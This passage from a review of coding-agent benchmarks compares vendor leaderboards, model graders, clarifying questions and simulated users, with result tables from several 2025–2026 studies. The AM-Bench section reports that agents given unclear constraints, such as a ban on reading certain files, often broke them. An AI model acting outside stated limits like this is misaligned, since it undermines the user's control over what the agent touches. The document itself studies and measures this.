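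A drawback of keeping tasks secret is that outsiders can't look for faulty ones. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info", but the second label isn't necessarily better. OpenAI and others found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its public tasks, and nobody outside Cognition can do the same with FrontierCode. Epoch AI's scores for FrontierCode and CursorBench also come from the companies' own leaderboards, so they aren't independent confirmation.

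Both companies rank products that they sell. Cognition advertised its model SWE-2 with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. Almost seven weeks later, SWE-2 scored 23.9% on version 2.0 and fell from third to sixth among the eight models compared. The drop isn't good evidence that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, because Kimi K3, the model it built SWE-2 from, fell just as far. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. Cognition also published the new results even though its own model dropped three places, so it isn't obviously bending them.

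Cursor's home page promotes the Grok models next to its evaluations, but Grok 4.7 ranks eighth of the 12 models on CursorBench. Anthropic calls Cursor an "unusually neutral" judge in an article about how well its own Claude Fable 5 did on the benchmark. Companies that run benchmarks also have a less visible influence, because they decide which models, tasks and criteria to include. Cursor's December list, for example, had no GPT-6 model.

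### When the grader is a model

Model graders can favour code that resembles their own. Snorkel's validation agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also judges code quality with GPT-5.4, and Anthropic and OpenAI models lead the table. But the results show no simple favouritism. Only 41% of GPT-5.4's correct solutions passed the quality checks, compared with 49% for Gemini 4 Argon and 51% for MiniMax M3.

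Stability is a bigger concern. On an early version of Snorkel's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 16.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.0%. With the same agent program and effort settings, they now score 29.5% and 30.5%, so Claude's lead has shrunk from 8 points to 1. The models are the same, so the tasks, the grading or the run conditions must have changed.

### Short prompts or hard tasks

Low scores on these benchmarks don't show how much short prompts hurt, because the tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench and the graders check quality as well as correctness. Kim and colleagues could measure the effect of a shorter description in RealSWE because they kept the tasks and tests the same. None of the three companies has published a comparison like that.

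Snorkel comes closest to measuring the effect of short messages. Each of its tasks has a second, "guided" version that adds hints without prescribing the solution. In July 2026, about half the tasks had never been solved to the full standard with the short message, but agents solved all except about five with the guided one. So most of the tasks are possible, and missing information probably accounts for some of the failures. The hints may also have made the programming itself easier, and counting a task as solved when any one agent succeeds is a generous standard. Scores for each model on both versions would give a better estimate of how much the short messages reduce success, and a third version that added only the missing requirements would separate that effect from the help with programming.

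## SWE-Interact and SWE-TaskFlow: one message or a conversation

When a short request leaves out details, a benchmark can add hints, but a person at work can send another message, as with the missing header in the invented case.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under three conditions. In the first, the agent got the full issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the second, it got only a summary by GPT-4o, which was told to make it too abstract for a coding agent to solve the task. In the third, the agent got the summary and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, which had the full issue, the discussion and the names of the files to change. If the answer wasn't in that material, the simulated user replied that it didn't have the information.

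All six models resolved more tasks when they could ask questions. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages are higher than the share of the loss that asking recovered. For example, an agent that resolves 60 tasks with full issues, 30 with summaries and 54 after asking reaches 90% of its full-issue score but recovers 80% of the loss.

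The agents were also told that the user was withholding details and that they had to ask for them. Without such instructions, the models almost never asked anything. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a random mix of full issues and summaries and let them decide whether to ask questions. A mild prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that its success depended on having all the details.

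| Model | Mild prompt: summaries with no question | Mild prompt: full issues with a needless question | Strong prompt: summaries with no question | Strong prompt: full issues with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
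| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 asked more often when it should and less often when it shouldn't. Llama asked almost every time, whatever it was given. The Sonnet models also asked better questions, because they searched the project first and then asked about behaviour they couldn't learn from the code. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a person reporting a bug wouldn't know.

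The summaries left out more detail than real vague requests do. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with SWE-bench issues that people had marked as underspecified, the real issues more often included error messages, code and steps to reproduce the bug. The experiment therefore probably overstates both the usual loss and the gain from asking.

Some newer models still rarely ask users questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models underspecified office tasks and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

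Agents may be more likely to ask about unclear instructions when they can't continue without an answer. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from mid-2026 on 48 practical computer tasks. Each task had a full description and six variants in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous wording in all three cases. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, partly because many agents stopped to ask. When a constraint was unclear, such as a ban on reading certain files, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

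Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the agent's average result on the full description. By this estimate, answers would have prevented much of the unfinished work but few of the broken constraints, presumably because an agent with no information about a rule has no reason to ask about it. Similarly, in the header row example, an agent can fix the crash and finish without suspecting that there was a choice.

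### A simulated user who inspects the work

People often notice such gaps only when they see the result, so the simulated user in Scale AI's *SWE-INTERACT* reviews the agent's code as well as answering questions. The benchmark has 75 complex tasks, 25 each from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE Atlas, another Scale AI benchmark. The simulated user has the full task description but opens with a brief request, and accepts almost any reasonable plan. Each time the agent finishes a version, the user can search the project and read the changes before asking for one correction. *SWE-INTERACT* grades the final code with the original tests and criteria.

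The user imitates SWE-chat's expert nitpicker. In one task, the agent had to let a single network connection carry several streams of data. The user asked for a quick plan and left the file layout to the agent. Over the next few messages, it demanded an exact list of settings, six counters with exact names, and a method that returns a stream's number. A benchmark prompt would have listed all of this at the start.

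| Model | Resolution rate, one full message | Resolution rate, conversation | Cost per attempt, one full message | Cost per attempt, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 | $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 | $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 | $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not listed | not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96 | $6.10 |

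The two best models lost about half their successes, far more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.5 points, or about two tasks, which could easily be noise.

A model then labelled the causes of 287 failed attempts. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. So agents often failed even though the user had told them what was needed, which a benchmark that gives the full request in one message wouldn't have revealed. But about 12% of the labels were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned. For example, the user asked for a function that checks web addresses against a list of allowed sites. The agent wrote one, but it failed because the tests called the function without a list and expected a built-in default that the user hadn't mentioned.

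The nitpicking seems to account for little of the fall. Scale AI also tried a neutral simulated user that gives the requirements when the agent asks. GPT-5.5 resolved 48.0% of the tasks with one full message, 29.3% with the neutral user and 25.3% with the nitpicker. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figures were 50.7%, 29.3% and 22.7%. Scores may have dropped even with the neutral user because the simulator lost details when it rephrased the description, or because the agents coped badly with planning, asking and submitting in stages.

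The choice of model to play the user also affects the results. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 22.7% of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did, while GPT-5.5's own result hardly changed (25.3% and 24.0%). The best agent therefore changed with the user model, although a gap of a few points on 75 tasks is weak evidence for any ranking.

### How long real sessions are

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), researchers at the code-editor company JetBrains, collected 4,782 agent sessions from the company's users for *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*. The user sent one message in 50.9% of the sessions and at least three in 33%. A test with a single message therefore resembles the most common session, but by subtraction, roughly 10,000 of the sample's about 14,000 messages come from sessions with three or more.

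The first message averaged 31 words, and later ones averaged 16 to 19. In the RealSWE study, the opening requests from SWE-chat for new code or debugging were very roughly eight times as long. Pasted text may explain part of the gap, but the typical length of a real request clearly depends on whose requests are collected.

Slinko and colleagues then studied only the longer sessions, using a model to sort each message into one of 16 types. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of messages and new features 18.9%, while the two together account for 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. General programming questions made up 9.7% and questions about the project's own code 6.1%. People also switched between types. Someone might ask for a feature, then ask how the existing code behaves, then ask for a plan and finally a review.

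The shares are approximate. Three models that sorted the same 100 sessions agreed on 76% of the labels on average, and there were no human labels to check them against. Comparisons between sources are more reliable than the individual shares because one model sorted all the sources by the same rules. In SWE-chat, people mostly asked the agent to run things or make plans. In DataClaw, a collection of sessions that users had shared, short commands to run something were the most common. A third collection, SpecStory, was the most similar to the JetBrains sessions but had more planning.

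### Splitting an issue into three messages

Slinko and colleagues' method, SWE-TaskFlow, turns existing benchmark tasks into conversations without simulating a user. A model splits each task description into three messages, which are sent in a fixed order. It must keep every requirement, add none, copy technical names exactly, and make sure the agent can act on each message when it arrives. The code, the solution and the hidden tests stay the same. Of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, 700 passed these and other checks.

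The method can also insert questions about how the project works. Each has a hidden reference answer, and a script must show that the project contains the evidence for the answer. In the final set, 255 of the 700 tasks have one to three such questions.

Slinko and colleagues choose where the questions go by scoring how closely the benchmark matches real sessions in three respects: the number of messages, the types of message, and which type follows which. Each is scored as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The overall score is 100 times the cube root of the product of the three. The split tasks alone get 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582, for an overall score of 59.6. Adding questions in the best positions raises these to 0.840, 0.815 and 0.688, for an overall score of 77.8. The original SWE-Bench Pro prompts score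 0 overall, because none has the three messages that the target requires and a single zero makes the product zero.

The score doesn't measure how long, vague or casual the messages are. The split messages keep all the requirements and exact names from SWE-Bench Pro, so a benchmark could match the JetBrains sessions perfectly on this score even if its messages read nothing like the ones in those sessions.

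In a pilot, four models attempted the 700 tasks three times with the request in one message and three times with it split across several. Splitting roughly doubled the cost. The resolution rate rose for some models and fell for others, usually by no more than the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

SWE-Interact's agents had large losses, but they also faced other difficulties. In SWE-TaskFlow, the three messages cover all the requirements and arrive whatever the agent does. In SWE-Interact, the user may forget a requirement, and an agent can submit before hearing them all. In most attempts, Kimi K2.6 did so after a single correction. SWE-Interact's agents also have to rebuild code they wrote on a wrong guess, and Scale AI deliberately picked complicated tasks. Receiving a description in pieces therefore seems to do little harm by itself, at least for the four models in the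 pilot. The pilot can't show which of the other difficulties matters most.

### Realistic for whom?

Slinko and colleagues conclude from the differences between the four sets of sessions that no single benchmark can be realistic for everyone. They ask benchmark builders to name the people, product and kind of session they want to represent, measure how those people use the product, and publish the measurements with a date, because habits change with the tools. A pattern taken from another product is not an adequate substitute. When they tried to match SWE-TaskFlow to SWE-chat instead, on a set of 64 tasks, the best version scored only 45.6.

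They also warn against matching too closely how often each kind of request occurs. A request to delete data may be rare, but a mistake there is serious, so they recommend a separate set of tests for rare and risky requests.

The sessions are good evidence that usage differs, though some of the variation probably reflects who chose to share their logs. It is less clear that a benchmark has to copy the pattern of use. A company choosing a model needs the benchmark to rank the candidates as its own engineers would, and a benchmark with an unrealistic mix might do that just as well. In the pilot, neither splitting the tasks nor adding questions produced a stable change in resolution rates, and moving the questions had no consistent effect. The doubled cost is the best evidence from the pilot that the pattern matters, particularly for buyers who compare models by price.

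SWE-TaskFlow leaves out plans and code reviews, even though the sessions contain both, because Slinko and colleagues don't know how to verify them automatically. They prefer to report these as missing rather than include messages they can't grade.

### How well models imitate users

Fixed messages have the advantage of being the same for every agent, but unlike a simulated user, they can't react to what an agent does. How much a benchmark gains from those reactions depends on whether the simulated user reacts as a person would.

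The most thorough comparison with real people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 models played customers in the same 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, complained less and volunteered more information. One might give a name, an email address, an order number and a date in a single message, where a person would only ask for help with a return. Short messages made up 29% of those written by people and 1% of those written by GPT-4o.

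*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer, similar to the 8-point variation for Claude Opus 4.8 in SWE-Interact. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

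Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to coding. The user in SWE-Interact also behaves in nearly the opposite way, because it is instructed to hold details back, so SWE-Interact's results could be too low instead of too high.

How the user behaves can also change what a test measures. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, had six models question simulated users about 341 games, small apps and websites. The users were based on three types from SWE-chat. Conversations with expert users were short and productive. Those with vague users were longer and yielded little, and users who changed their minds often revealed new requirements late. SWE-Interact has only the nitpicker, so its scores don't show how agents would do with these other users.

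*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in coding, using 89 recorded sessions, most of them prepared by Wu and colleagues for SWE-Together. Its simulated user starts from a list of what the person wanted, what satisfied them, and what prompted each request. For example, if the person asked for a hint in the program only after a code review suggested one, the simulated user waits for such a suggestion before asking. SWE-Together's simulator instead has a script of the person's later messages and decides when to send each one.

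At each point where the person had replied, the simulators wrote their own replies, and a judging model rated how similar these were to the person's in content and style. The researchers also let the simulators steer new agents through whole sessions and counted the sessions with certain errors.

| Simulated user | Similarity of a single reply (0–100) | Similarity of three replies in a row | Sessions with a request the person never made | Sessions where it let the agent continue but the person had stepped in |
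|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 52.2% | 5.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 44.9% | 96.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 31.4 | 70.2% | 3.4% |
| Plain list of goals | 26.3 | 24.8 | 64.0% | 1.7% |

Even the best score, 53.2, equals an average rating of about 3.1 on the judge's five-point scale. The simulators also had an advantage, because the researchers had extracted the list of wishes, or the script, from the sessions the simulators had to imitate. A simulator would probably do worse with a person it had no record of. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SWE-Interact, however, because its user plays a general type rather than a particular person, and for this test the researchers removed its ability to inspect the code.

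Kim, Wu and Kim also tested whether the simulated users reward better behaviour. For each session, they instructed one agent to repeat the actions that the person had objected to and another to avoid them. With a faithful simulator, the second agent should achieve more with fewer messages from the user. It did better in 66.3% of comparisons with SWE-WhatIf's simulator, but in only 50.6% with SWE-Interact's, which is about chance. SWE-Interact's simulator often asked for extra work, such as another look at the changes, whichever agent it was talking to.

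People rated the simulated users more favourably than the judging model did. Sixteen users of coding agents supplied their own sessions and read up to three further exchanges between a simulated version of themselves and each of three agents. They fully recognised themselves in 49% of the simulated replies and partly in 38%, and rejected 13% as unlike them. Five found the simulated version too formal or wordy, and three found that it kept insisting on something they would have let go. The group was small and the excerpts were short, and recognising a plausible message is easier than predicting what one would have typed.

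The same study gives some evidence that the best model depends on how people use it. Kim, Wu and Kim ranked five models on 58 sessions by the share of the user's goals they met, with a penalty if the simulated user had to send more messages than the real user had and a bonus if it sent fewer. In the 32 sessions whose opening request stated at most two of the user's criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Sol third. In the 26 sessions with more detailed openings, GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Opus 5.5 third. With detailed requests the two met nearly the same share of goals (63.5% and 65.1%), so GPT-6 Sol led because it needed fewer messages. Each model attempted each session only once, so a few unusual sessions could have reversed the order.
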